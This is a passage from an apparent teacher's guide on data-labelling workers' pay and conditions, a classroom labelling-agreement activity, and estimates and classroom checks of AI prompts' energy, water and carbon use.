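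Kenya has the most detailed recent figures. Fairwork (2025) reports that Sama, an American company that employs over 3,000 people there to label data, raised its lowest salary to about $238 a month in August 2025. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, carried out with their own organisation, the Data Labelers Association. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover a self-employed data worker's living and working costs, as calculated by WageIndicator. The survey was small and voluntary, and it took place during mass layoffs.

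For richer countries, Furze (2026), in *Teaching AI Ethics 2026*, gives rates from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI.

| Work | Reported pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General labelling, lowest rate | A$6 a day or less | Yang, ten interviews |
| Labelling through a platform, Peru | Aimed for $10–15 a day, sometimes made $1–3 | Fairwork, one worker |
| Kenyan data workers, main job only | Average of about $170 a month for women and $200 for men | WageIndicator, 57 workers |
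| Sama employees in Kenya | At least $238 a month | Fairwork, company salary floor |
| Basic labelling, Canada, Europe and the US | $16–25 an hour | Furze, one company |
| Ranking and evaluating answers, same company | $40–75 an hour | Furze, one company |
| Rare specialist tasks | A$400–800 an hour | Yang, ten interviews |

Pupils will point out, correctly, that $238 buys more in Nairobi than in London, but Sama workers told Fairwork that they still lived hand to mouth and sometimes relied on loans. Fairwork also criticised Sama's living wage calculation because it left out the cost of feeding dependants.

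Contracts can be as big a problem as pay. GIZ describes contracts of less than six months and platforms that treat workers as independent contractors, usually without sick pay or a minimum wage. Joan Kinyua, the president of the Data Labelers Association, recalls in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that people could work for a full month, receive nothing and have nobody to report it to. Fairwork's survey of 776 online workers in 100 countries, not all of them data workers, found that 31 per cent had gone unpaid for some work. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a former moderator in Nairobi says her employer repeatedly left her waiting "on the bench" for months without a stable income.

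The evidence of harm is serious, but it doesn't show how common harm is across the workforce. Furze cites a report that more than 140 Kenyan moderators in a lawsuit against Meta had been diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, but people who sue over an injury are more likely than their colleagues to have one. Furze also cites a 2025 survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, which recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm. GIZ adds that secrecy agreements can make the harm worse, because workers feel unable to talk about what they have seen, even to a therapist.

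Many workers also value the job. One of He's interviewees, Zhang Na, was labelling data for self-driving cars when she recognised a road sign from near her home. She realised that a mistake could send a neighbour down a dangerous road, and now checks road signs and building works wherever she walks. In Kenya, a student whom Fairwork calls Abdi bought a laptop with his student loan and paid his way through university with online work, starting on a data-labelling platform. He likes the flexibility but objects to high commissions and sudden account suspensions. Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months studying platform workers in Bangladesh for *Ghostcrafting AI*. These workers saw the work as a route to prestige and a better life, despite low and unreliable pay.

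### What has changed since the 2023 reports

Most teaching materials use a story from *TIME* magazine, which reported in January 2023 that Sama employees in Nairobi had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter. The employees took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The work began in November 2021, and Sama cancelled the contract in February 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so lessons should describe the work in the past tense.

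Furze writes that OpenAI believed it was paying the workers $12.50 an hour, and wonders where the difference went. *TIME* reported that OpenAI's contract with Sama set the $12.50 rate, which Sama said also covered managers and overheads. A worker on $2 an hour received 16 per cent of what OpenAI paid. Older pupils can draw the chain from OpenAI to Sama to the worker, label it with the two hourly rates and discuss who could have changed each one.

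Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023. That year, Fairwork initially gave the company zero points out of ten, then raised the score to five after Sama provided more evidence and promised 24 changes. In 2025 the score fell to three. Fairwork found improvements, including contracts that last as long as the project, but it couldn't confirm seven of the promised changes, and Sama still offered nobody a permanent contract. Sama refused to let Fairwork visit its sites or survey all staff, so Fairwork relied on documents, meetings with managers and interviews with 32 workers.

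Workers have also organised. Moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union in May 2023, and a global alliance of moderators' unions followed in April 2025. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed a former moderator's case against Meta to go to trial in Kenya.

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. It deals with pay, safety, social security and management by algorithm, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). It covers self-employed people as well as employees, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the treaty addresses. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it may do less for the staff of outsourcing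 companies such as Sama than for people who find tasks through a platform.

AI is also taking over some of the work. All ten of Yang's interviewees said they were getting less of it and that the remaining tasks were harder and slower. Furze argues that demand for data work is growing, and Oxford Economics' *Impact of Data Annotation* (2025) forecasts that the American market will grow from $2.7–5 billion in 2024 to $10.3–19 billion in 2030. The interviewees and the forecast could both be right if companies spend more on specialists and less on people who draw boxes on images, but nobody has the worldwide figures to check.

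### Twenty messages, rude or fine

This activity suits pupils aged about nine and over. The teacher makes up 20 short, mild messages, such as "Nice goal, for once", "Move, that's my seat" and "lol whatever". Two pupils, working alone and without talking, label each message "rude" or "fine". This takes about ten minutes, including the instructions. Suppose they get these results.

| | B says rude | B says fine | Total |
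|---|---|---|---|
| A says rude | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| A says fine | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

They agree on 6 + 9 = 15 of the 20 messages, or 75 per cent. Younger pupils can go straight to the disagreements. Pupils aged 13 or over can work out how much better 75 per cent is than chance, because two people who labelled the messages without reading them would also agree on some.

A says "rude" 9 times in 20, which is 0.45, and B says it 8 times, which is 0.40. If each of them handed out labels at random at those rates, both would say "rude" 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 of the time. Both would say "fine" 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 of the time. They would therefore agree on about 51 per cent of messages by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between labellers, compares the agreement beyond chance that they achieved with the most they could have achieved:

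(0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.24 / 0.49 ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so these two labellers are about halfway between. The figure is rough because there are only 20 messages. If A changed one of the three "rude" labels that only A gave to "fine", kappa would rise to 0.58.

Professionals also disagree about labels, though pupils may expect them to do much better. In 2022, OpenAI reported that the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Their task was different from the pupils' and probably harder, but the result shows that disagreement doesn't come only from childish or careless labelling.

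The five disagreements are the most useful part of the lesson. "Nice goal, for once" might be a joke between friends or a jibe at someone who never gets picked. Pupils should say what they would need to know to decide. This is usually who sent the message to whom, which a data worker often can't find out. The pupils can then write a rule, such as "Label it rude if it could upset a stranger", and relabel the five messages. They will probably agree more often, but only because they are following the same rule, and another class might write a different one.

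The teacher can then ask whose labels the company should use. A filter that copied A's labels would block three messages that B thinks are fine and let through two that B thinks are rude. The people who receive those messages would never know that the two labellers had disagreed.

For the discussion of pay, the teacher announces a made-up rate of 2p a message. If A labelled the 20 messages in four minutes, A would earn 40p, or £6 an hour at the same speed. The teacher then changes the terms.

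- The company pays only for labels that match B's. A now gets 30p, or £4.50 an hour, although B was never the expert.
- For every hour of labelling, A spends another 15 minutes waiting for tasks, without pay. The rate falls to £3.60 an hour.
- The company pays nothing for a batch unless 98 per cent of the labels are right. A gets nothing, and in a batch of 20 a single mismatch would have had the same result.

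The last rule is realistic. GIZ reports that employers often demand 98 or 99 per cent accuracy from workers, who may lose the job or have to work extra hours if they fall short. Kanyugi says that a client promised him £10 for a dozen photos or videos of children playing, then rejected one and paid nothing for the set. Pupils who did the lesson on consent may ask whether anyone asked the children for permission.

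### What the game leaves out

Ten minutes of labelling is fun, and some pupils will think it would make a nice job. The game can't convey what it is like to label for eight hours, to need the money for rent, or to have software record every pause. GIZ describes moderators who get only seconds for each item, in queues of hundreds or thousands per shift. A teacher should tell pupils what the game leaves out and then read a short extract from a worker's own account of the hours and pay, rather than simulate the conditions by shouting at pupils or making them label for an hour.

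Pupils must never see real moderation material, even in a mild or blurred form. It has harmed adults who chose the job and had some preparation for it. Some of it is illegal to show or possess. A teacher can't know which pupils have experienced violence or abuse. No learning outcome requires the material, since a 14-year-old can understand, without seeing any cruel pictures, that somebody has to look at them. The same caution applies to detailed written descriptions. The messages in the activity should be invented, because real ones from the class chat would single out a particular child.

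### Materials for lessons

The best first-hand source is the Data Workers' Inquiry, an online collection in which data workers investigate their own workplaces and publish the results as films, podcasts and essays. *From Data Workers to Data Workers* (Aaliyah and Omar, 2026) is a podcast made with the Data Labelers Association about how Kenyan labellers organised. Its licence lets teachers cut it to five minutes if they give credit. *Data Workers Organizing* is a documentary about the moderators' union by Mathenge, who had led a Sama team on the OpenAI project.

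Teachers should choose extracts to play in class rather than send pupils to browse the site, because it also hosts an essay by Michael Geoffrey Asia, who annotated pornography and then posed as sex chatbots. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) tells his story and is useful background for teachers, but it is unsuitable for pupils in this age range.

Fairwork's reports are written for adults, but two parts work well with pupils of 12 to 15. One is the scoring system, which has five principles (pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation) worth two points each. Pupils can score an invented company and argue about the marks. They need to know that a missing point means Fairwork lacked evidence, which doesn't prove that the company behaved badly. The other part is the workers' stories, which work best if pupils read Abdi's alongside Alejandra's, because either one alone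 will give them the wrong idea. Alejandra, a Peruvian who labelled data for the platform Appen, found the work exciting at first, then spent whole days checking for tasks and finally lost her account without an explanation.

Furze's notes are the most practical for planning because they suggest questions for existing subjects such as English, geography and business studies. The notes carry a content warning. Some of the questions assume the answer. For example, "How does AI reproduce colonial patterns of extraction?" would be better as "How is data work like colonial trade, and how is it different?" A few facts also need checking. Furze gives the platform Remotasks one point out of ten, but it has two in Fairwork's 2025 ratings. Furze also says that the EU's AI Act requires transparency about data workers. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document how they labelled their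 data, which is different from revealing who did the labelling or what they earned.

*AI Training Costs*, a one-page dilemma from the University of Groningen's Jantina Tammes School, is a quick way to start. The head of an AI company must either keep labelling cheap or pay workers more. The dilemma gives no figures, so most pupils will choose to pay more. Adding a budget makes the choice harder.

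### Whether pupils learn from this

Few studies, if any, seem to test what school pupils learn about data work. The science-centre workshop comes closest among the main studies of pupils, but it included only some reading about data workers and no test. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) evaluated a programme of five AI lessons with 205 pupils. One lesson covers ethics and another careers and industries, but none is mainly about data work.

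There is also little research on older students. *Computational Thinking with Computer Vision* (2025) describes an introductory computer science course in which students read about data labelling and wrote down their reactions. One thought the industry was "unethical, but it's probably a net good for society". Another wanted the law to guarantee workers minimum benefits and full pay. These responses are thoughtful, but students wrote them straight after reading, so they don't show what the students had learned. *Reflection AI* (2025), by Fairwork researchers, recommends using the scoring system in university teaching but does not test whether this works.

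Cao and Lin (2026), in *Youth urged to question invisible labor behind AI*, give a good reason to teach about data labellers even before such lessons have been tested: teenagers looking for flexible online income may end up doing this work themselves. Until then, teachers can run a small check by asking pupils, before the lesson and again a few weeks later, to name everyone who helped to make a chatbot.

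### Should people avoid these products?

Sooner or later a pupil will say, "Then we shouldn't use it." *Reflection AI* similarly argues that if a chatbot's suppliers pay below the minimum wage or demand unpaid work, users should treat this as a warning and look for an alternative. Fairwork's scores seem to get results, since platforms made 56 changes between its 2023 and 2025 ratings. Buyers also have some power, because a company that fears losing customers has a reason to make more changes.

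The workers' organisations mostly ask for work and better conditions, not a boycott. The global alliance of moderators wants direct employment, higher pay, mental health support and the right to organise. When Meta ended its contract with Sama, more than 1,000 Kenyans lost their jobs, and the Data Labelers Association began looking for new organisations that would create work. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, told WageIndicator, "These tech companies are providing us with work." He wanted the companies to find out about pay and conditions, not to leave. Few of these workers could easily move to a job that paid as well, so a successful boycott might hurt them first.

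This reply is strong, but it doesn't cover every kind of data work. Better terms would solve most of the problems with labelling road signs, but watching abuse for a living would still be harmful, so the aim there should probably be to reduce the hours people spend doing it. He proposes that AI systems filter out the worst material first, leaving people to judge the cases that need context. Workers who now depend on that income would still need other jobs.

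A boycott is also difficult because pupils have no reliable way to find out which chatbot has the best-treated workers. Fairwork scores data-work suppliers rather than chatbots, and AI companies rarely publish a full list of their suppliers. Pupils can still decline to use a product on principle, and a teacher should respect that. A class that wants to do something more useful could write to the company that supplies the school's AI tools and ask who labels its data, what the lowest-paid workers earn, and whether the workers get sick pay.

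## Teaching about energy, water and carbon

Pupils can't measure a data centre's energy or water use themselves, so lessons on AI's environmental impact have to rely on published estimates, which vary enormously. Google reports that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot uses 0.26 millilitres of water, while the French company Mistral reports 45 millilitres for an answer of about 300 words. Both figures could be right because the companies counted different things. Teachers who have worked through one estimate will find it much easier to judge the others.

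### Estimating the cost of one prompt

The energy a computer uses is its power multiplied by the time it runs. An imaginary server that draws 6,000 watts uses 6,000 watt-hours (Wh) in an hour. The building needs extra electricity, mostly for cooling, so engineers multiply this by the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is all the electricity the site uses divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.1 brings the total to 6,600 Wh. If the server answered 27,500 prompts in that hour, each one used 6,600 ÷ 27,500 = 0.24 Wh.

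Google got the same answer by measuring real machines. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power that Gemini's computers drew in May 2025 and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, about what a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the processors and memory around them used 0.06 Wh, and machines on standby and the building itself used about 0.02 Wh each.

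Google calculates the water use by multiplying the computers' share of the energy, 0.22 Wh, by the water its data centres evaporate, which averages 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 1.15 millilitres per Wh. That gives 0.22 × 1.15 ≈ 0.25 millilitres, or about five drops. Google's published figure is 0.26, presumably because it used unrounded numbers.

The carbon sum works the same way. Companies usually report greenhouse gases as carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Google counts 94 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, or 0.094 grams per watt-hour, so a prompt's 0.24 watt-hours of electricity account for 0.24 × 0.094 ≈ 0.023 grams. Another 0.01 grams or so, mainly from making the computers, brings the total to about 0.03 grams.

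Some of Google's choices keep these figures low. The 94 grams includes credit for clean electricity that Google pays for. The grids that supply its data centres emitted 345 grams per kilowatt-hour on average, which would give about 0.09 grams per prompt, three times as much. The water figure covers cooling but not the water that power stations use. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that researchers get a far higher figure when they include that water. Google also leaves out training, the wider internet and the pupil's own device.

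Using a median matters too. Suppose four prompts take 0.2 Wh each and a fifth takes 10 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh, but the mean is 2.16 Wh, and it is the mean that gives the total when multiplied by five. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for a query to a large model. A billion queries at that rate would take 0.31 gigawatt-hours (GWh), but the researchers estimated the total at 0.7 GWh, presumably because some queries take far more than the median.

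### From one prompt to a whole class

If 28 pupils each send ten typical text prompts, they use 28 × 10 × 0.24 Wh ≈ 67 Wh. Heating a litre of water by 1 °C takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so bringing it from 20 °C to boiling takes 336 kilojoules, or 93 Wh, and a kettle uses a little more because some heat is lost. The class's prompts use less electricity than boiling that litre. By Google's figures, they also use 73 millilitres of water, about a third of a glass, and cause about 8 grams of emissions. The pupils' own computers probably use more electricity than the prompts, since 28 laptops drawing 20 watts each would use 560 Wh in an hour.

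Google's measurement is now well over a year old, though journalists were still quoting it in November 2026. The newest comparison is *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates from 13 sources. Bahi adjusted the estimates to cover roughly the same equipment and arrived at 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. At 0.34 Wh per answer, the class used 95 Wh, enough to boil about one litre of water, or nearly three litres if the highest figure is right. Five estimates for mainstream chatbots, made in different ways, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, so teachers can be fairly confident in using the one-litre comparison for short text answers.

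It doesn't work for everything pupils might do with AI. A reasoning model writes long working, often hidden, before it replies. An agent carries out a task in many steps and runs the model again at each one. The table gives Bahi's figures for these and other uses.

| One use | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | 28 pupils, once each (Wh) | Length at 1 cm per short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 10 | 1 cm |
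| Image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 34 | 3.6 cm |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 81 | 8.5 cm |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 130 | 14 cm |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3,500 | 3.6 m |
| Task given to an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 4,200 | 4.4 m |

Pupils of about nine and over can use the last column for an activity. They guess the order of the six uses, then mark the lengths on a corridor floor with tape. Boiling a litre of water is about 3 metres. Older pupils can add the ranges. The range for video runs from 13 centimetres to 28 metres, so they may have to continue the tape outside, which will help them remember how uncertain the figure is.

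The uncertainty has several causes. One modelling study supplied nine of the ten estimates behind Bahi's reasoning figure, and the agent figure comes from a single analyst. Models also differ in how much energy they use. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured between 7 and 320 Wh for one video, and found that energy per image varied twentyfold between models. Resolution and the number of frames mattered as much as the size of the model. Some researchers measure only the graphics chips because they are the easiest part to meter. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested a coding agent and found that measuring only those chips would have missed about 44 per cent of the energy.

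### Small prompts and a large total

Worldwide figures can help pupils who have done the kettle sum see why people worry about AI's energy use. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 trillion watt-hours, of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. The IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

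Most of that electricity powers services other than AI, such as banking, maps, films and messages. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts the use of AI-focused data centres at 155 TWh in 2025 and estimates that AI took about 0.5 per cent of the world's electricity. AI's use is growing much faster than the rest, though. The IEA reports that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

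Chatbot questions explain little of this. Suppose people send 10 billion prompts a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and each uses a generous 1 Wh. That is 10 GWh a day, or 3.65 TWh a year, about 2 per cent of what AI-focused data centres used. Ritchie calls the rest a "missing" energy puzzle. Some of it goes on training and video. Much of it may go on AI that people hardly notice, such as summaries in search results, recommended posts, advertising and translation. AI companies don't publish a breakdown, so if a pupil asks where the electricity goes, a teacher can say that outsiders don't fully know.

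The total can also grow while each prompt uses less energy. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. But if each answer takes half the energy and people ask for three times as many, the total still rises by half. Economists call one version of this the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient leads people to use so much more of it that the saving disappears.

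People are also moving to uses that take more energy. Oviedo and colleagues calculated that if one in ten of a billion daily queries became a long reasoning query, the total would rise from 0.7 to 1.7 GWh a day, although better hardware and software could bring it back to 0.8. Bahi calculates that a billion people who each asked for five short answers a day would together draw 0.07 gigawatts on average. If each of them instead asked for twenty short answers and gave ten tasks to agents, they would draw 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's data centres in 2026. Bahi doesn't offer this as a forecast, but it shows why a figure for text prompts is a poor guide to future energy use. Kauf (2026) makes a similar point in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, with a comparison that pupils may enjoy. With the electricity data centres use today, simple chatbots could write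 more in a year than all the adults in the world could read.

Geography teachers may find the local figures more useful than the global ones. Data centres use over 20 per cent of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Ritchie. Kauf notes that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres being built in the United States lie within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. A town may face a new power line, a dispute over water or higher electricity bills even though AI's share of the world's electricity is small. The IEA says that whether prices rise where data centres open depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for upgrades.

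### Training compared with use

Oak National Academy's *The environmental impacts of AI* (2026), a lesson in its Year 8 unit, ends with a quiz that includes a question on which stage of an AI system's life is generally the most "resource-heavy and energy-intensive". Oak marks "training the model" as correct and "using the model" as wrong.

A popular chatbot probably uses more energy answering prompts than it took to train. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) concludes that AI's energy use "has already shifted decisively from training to inference". *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), gives estimates that pupils can check. As The Maritime Executive summarises them, training GPT-5 took about 100 GWh. ChatGPT answers about 2.5 billion prompts a day at 0.42 Wh each, which comes to 1.05 GWh a day, or 383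 GWh a year. At that rate, use overtakes training after about 95 days, or sooner if people also make images or videos with the model.

The estimate could understate the energy used in training, because companies also run experiments and abandon some models, and they rarely publish how much energy that takes. If hardly anyone uses a model, its use may also never consume as much energy as its training did. Oak is right if it means that training a model takes more energy than answering one question. One of the lesson's learning points, that training needs more energy and water than "basic AI tool usage", makes sense when read that way. However, the quiz question is about whole stages, so a pupil who has understood the numbers would lose the mark.

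A teacher can keep the lesson and replace the question with "Training took 100 GWh and answering takes 1.05 GWh a day. After how many days will answering have used more energy than training?" Pupils can work this out in a minute with a calculator and reuse the method when the numbers change.

Building a small model may give pupils the wrong idea of how much electricity it takes to train a large one, and teachers can use the same figures to correct this. Training GPT-5 took about two billion times as much electricity as training one of the models at the science-centre workshop.

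### Checking other claims in lesson materials

Oak also teaches that AI tools use more resources than ordinary searches, and that pupils should use a search engine to look up facts. Using a search engine is good advice because it leads pupils to sources they can check, but the claim about resources is uncertain. The usual comparison is between an early estimate of about 3 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt and the 0.3 Wh that Google published for a search in 2009. A short chat answer now uses about as much energy as that 2009 search. Google may well have made searching more efficient since, but it has also added AI summaries to many searches. The IEA estimates that even replacing all ordinary searches with simple AI prompts would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of the electricity data centres use.

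Oak covers minerals, land and electronic waste, which per-prompt figures mostly leave out. None of the per-task estimates in Bahi's database includes the energy needed to make the computers.

The Open University's *Sustainability of Generative AI* (2025), a 15-minute activity for its students that a teacher might borrow, has more serious problems. It gives 2.2 grams of CO2e for a ChatGPT query, about 70 times Google's figure for Gemini. One quiz question asks whether 250 queries or ten minutes in a car has the greater impact. The answer given is the car, at 560 grams to 550, but a 2 per cent gap is meaningless when estimates can differ by a factor of 70. Another question compares 1,000 queries with a ten-minute hot shower, and the answer given is the queries, at 2,200 grams to 2,000. By Google's figure, 1,000 prompts cause about 30 grams, far less than the shower.

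The 2.2-gram figure is plausible, but it should be given with a date and a model. It dates from 2024 and includes a share of training, which Google leaves out. Elsworth and colleagues report that emissions from the median Gemini prompt fell 44-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 1.3 grams in May 2024, closer to 2.2. For some models, 2.2 grams may be too low. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimated over 14 grams and more than 150 millilitres of water for a query to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, compared with less than 0.3 grams and 2 millilitres for the smallest models it tested.

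Some claims in teaching materials and news stories are easier to correct. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) is the UN's press release about the report that estimated GPT-5's training energy. Smart Water Magazine's article about the same report gives 50 to 70 GWh for training the older GPT-4.

| Claim | Found in | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text 1,000 times uses 9 per cent of a phone charge | The Open University | The same page gives 2.9 Wh per prompt. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would charge a 15 Wh phone battery about 190 times. |
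| Data centres' electricity use will "more than quadruple by 2030" | The Open University | The IEA expects it to roughly double. The activity's own reference list includes an article whose title says "twice". |
| Images are "by far" the most energy-intensive AI task | The Open University | A short video or an agent's task takes about 100 times as much. |
| Creating ChatGPT took 1,287 megawatt-hours | The Open University | This is a 2021 estimate for GPT-3, an earlier model. GPT-4 probably took about 40 to 50 times as much. |
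| Data centres "powering artificial intelligence" will use 945 TWh in 2030 | UNRIC | The IEA projects this for all data centres. AI-focused ones account for about half. |
| 770,000 people are 60 per cent of Sub-Saharan Africa's population | The Maritime Executive | The region has about 1.3 billion people, so it's 0.06 per cent. |

Pupils aged about 13 can find several of these errors themselves if the teacher gives them the right figure to compare. Physics World makes another error when it says that "day-to-day search queries" account for 80 to 90 per cent of data centres' energy costs. This can't be true, because most data centres aren't mainly for AI. The magazine probably means that everyday use accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of AI's energy, and training accounts for the rest.

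Water is the hardest subject to get right, because estimates differ both in the energy per prompt and in the water counted per unit of energy. The Open University gives 500 millilitres for every 20 to 50 prompts, or 10 to 25 millilitres each. Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030* reports that the UN study gives about 29 millilitres for a text prompt. The study's training figures, a billion litres for 100 GWh, equal 10 litres per kilowatt-hour. This is nearly nine times Google's rate because the study includes the water used to generate electricity. At that rate, a 0.42 Wh prompt would use about 4 millilitres. A prompt would need about 2.9 Wh to use 29 millilitres, which matches the old ChatGPT estimate, so the UN figure may combine a new water rate with an outdated energy figure.

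Teachers can say that a short AI answer uses between a few drops and about a teaspoon of water, depending on whether you count the water used by the power station. That is close enough for classroom use. To test any other figure, pupils can ask which task it describes, which equipment and water it includes, and when it was measured.

### What children did with a footprint calculator

*Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?* is the fullest study of how children think about AI's energy use, water use and carbon emissions. Aayushi Dangol and colleagues at the University of Washington built a website called EcoPrompt and tried it with 16 children aged 6 to 12 in two 90-minute sessions at a summer camp. The first session used a footprint calculator and the second a farm game. The children worked in groups of four or five, with two adults in each. The study had no control group and no test. All the children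 had worked with researchers on designs before, so they were probably more used to thinking aloud than most.

The children already knew more about AI's environmental impact than the researchers imply by calling it "invisible". Before the sessions, 13 of the 16 said that AI uses resources, and the other three weren't sure. When asked whether AI affects the environment, six said "a lot", seven said "maybe a little" and three didn't know.

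Most of the children didn't know where the resources go. They drew wind turbines, power lines and plugs leading to a device, and put the AI inside it. Willow, aged 6, put hers in the television. Arjun, aged 10, thought that the device needed electricity but AI itself didn't, "because the energy charges the device not the AI". This is a sensible theory for someone who has only seen the device, and a teacher can correct it by tracing a question from the device to a data centre and back.

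EcoPrompt's tutorial followed a question to a data centre, where computers use electricity, heat up and need water for cooling. The children could then ask a real chatbot questions and see an estimate of each answer's environmental impact, shown as drops of water, balloons of carbon dioxide and minutes of LED light. The researchers based the estimates on the method in *How Hungry is AI?*, which calculates electricity use from factors such as how long the model takes and how much power the hardware draws.

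One group began by asking the chatbot whether it needed water. The answer used two drops, which Leo, aged 8, thought was "a lot". He told it to use none, but it used one. Miles, aged 11, then asked an algebra question, and the answer used three drops of water and enough energy for 2.3 minutes of LED light. When he asked for a reply in one word, it used one drop and half a minute of light. The group concluded that long-winded answers waste water, and began to complain whenever the chatbot started with "Imagine...". Another group decided that harder questions use more resources because they need longer answers.

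Both groups were right that longer answers use more energy, because a chatbot runs the model once for each token it writes. But they used a calculator that works from a formula, so they could only find what was already in the formula. The rule also fails for reasoning models, which can write pages of hidden working before giving a one-word answer. A teacher can ask pupils to compare "What is 7 × 8?" with a logic puzzle whose answer is "yes".

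The tutorial either left some mistakes uncorrected or introduced them. Sofia, aged 10, explained that a question goes to a data centre, "where it gets the data", and that carbon "damages the ozone". The researchers treat her explanation as a sign of growing understanding, which it partly is, but they don't mention the error about ozone. Carbon dioxide warms the planet by trapping heat. The gases that damaged the ozone layer were chiefly those once common in fridges and spray cans. "Where it gets the data" also suggests that Sofia thought the model looks up its answers. Joon, aged 9, worked out that cooling turns water into mist, then reasoned that the mist becomes rain and so "produces more water". The water does come back as rain, but often somewhere else, so it doesn't help a town whose river is low.

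The children also had little sense of how much water is in a drop. Leo's group was shocked by two drops, while another group set its limit at 100 millilitres because that was "not that much". At 20 drops to the millilitre, 100 millilitres is 2,000 drops, enough for about 385 of Google's median prompts. Before using a calculator like this, pupils should count the drops it takes to fill a teaspoon.

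Adults can misjudge the scale too. The researchers say running the chatbot in the two sessions probably produced 1 to 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At Google's figure of 0.03 grams a prompt, even 1 kilogram would take over 33,000 prompts, or more than 2,000 from each child. Unless the researchers used a model that uses much more energy or counted something else, their estimate is far too high.

### Deciding what is worth asking

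The calculator led the children to argue about which questions were "worth it". One child suggested asking how many people were in the room, then called it a waste of energy because she could count them. Joon objected to asking how many Pringles cans a factory makes in a year because they could Google it. His group did ask why black Oreos look like poo, and afterwards Ravi, aged 7, decided they had wasted a drop. When the chatbot refused to give another group Bill Gates's credit card number, Arjun complained that they were "wasting water for nothing".

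These discussions are good because the children weighed the environmental impact of a question against what they would learn, and revised their view when an answer disappointed them. Joon's argument about Google is weaker than it sounds, because a search uses electricity too. The calculator also showed the children only the impact of asking AI. A question about Oreos may be worth a drop of water if it makes four children laugh, and a teacher should let pupils argue that it is.

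In the second session, groups ran a virtual farm beside a lake that they shared with farmers they couldn't see. Over five levels, they grew crops and dealt with problems such as pests and birds. They could often do a job by hand or use AI. For example, they could remove pests by clicking on each one or let AI do it at once. AI use on their own farm or elsewhere lowered the lake's health, and they lost if it reached zero.

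Several children refused to use AI. As the pests got faster, Chloe, aged 10, said, "Well, at least we're not using AI." Nadia, aged 9, admitted she was tempted to have AI draw her scarecrow because her own might look worse, but she drew it herself. In another group, the lake's health fell even though the players were avoiding AI. Miles shouted, "Yo, who's using AI?" and later concluded that "humans cannot be trusted". Arjun thought that AI and the people using it were "trying to get rid of all of our rivers".

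The game is good at showing how small uses of AI add up to affect a shared resource, and why one careful person can't protect it alone. It is much worse at teaching children to judge AI, because under its rules AI always harms the lake and manual work never does. Players water their crops throughout, but the researchers describe the lake's health as depending only on AI use. In reality, farming accounts for about 70 per cent of the fresh water that people withdraw. Players do have some choice to make, since AI can save them effort and help them set prices, but a child can refuse it by understanding the rules, without reasoning about whether AI's benefits justify its environmental harm.

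The researchers might reply that a game for six-year-olds needs simple rules, and that the adults asked questions as the children played. That is a fair defence of using it once, with a discussion afterwards. A better version would also penalise some manual choices, such as spraying pesticide near the lake. It would penalise a picture about four times as much as a short answer, and sometimes let AI save water, perhaps by forecasting rain. The last change would be realistic, because the IEA thinks that well-documented uses of AI in areas such as industry could save energy equal to 3 per cent of global consumption by 2035, if companies adopt them widely. Teachers who can't change the game can ask pupils afterwards which rule is least like real life, and have them write a new one.

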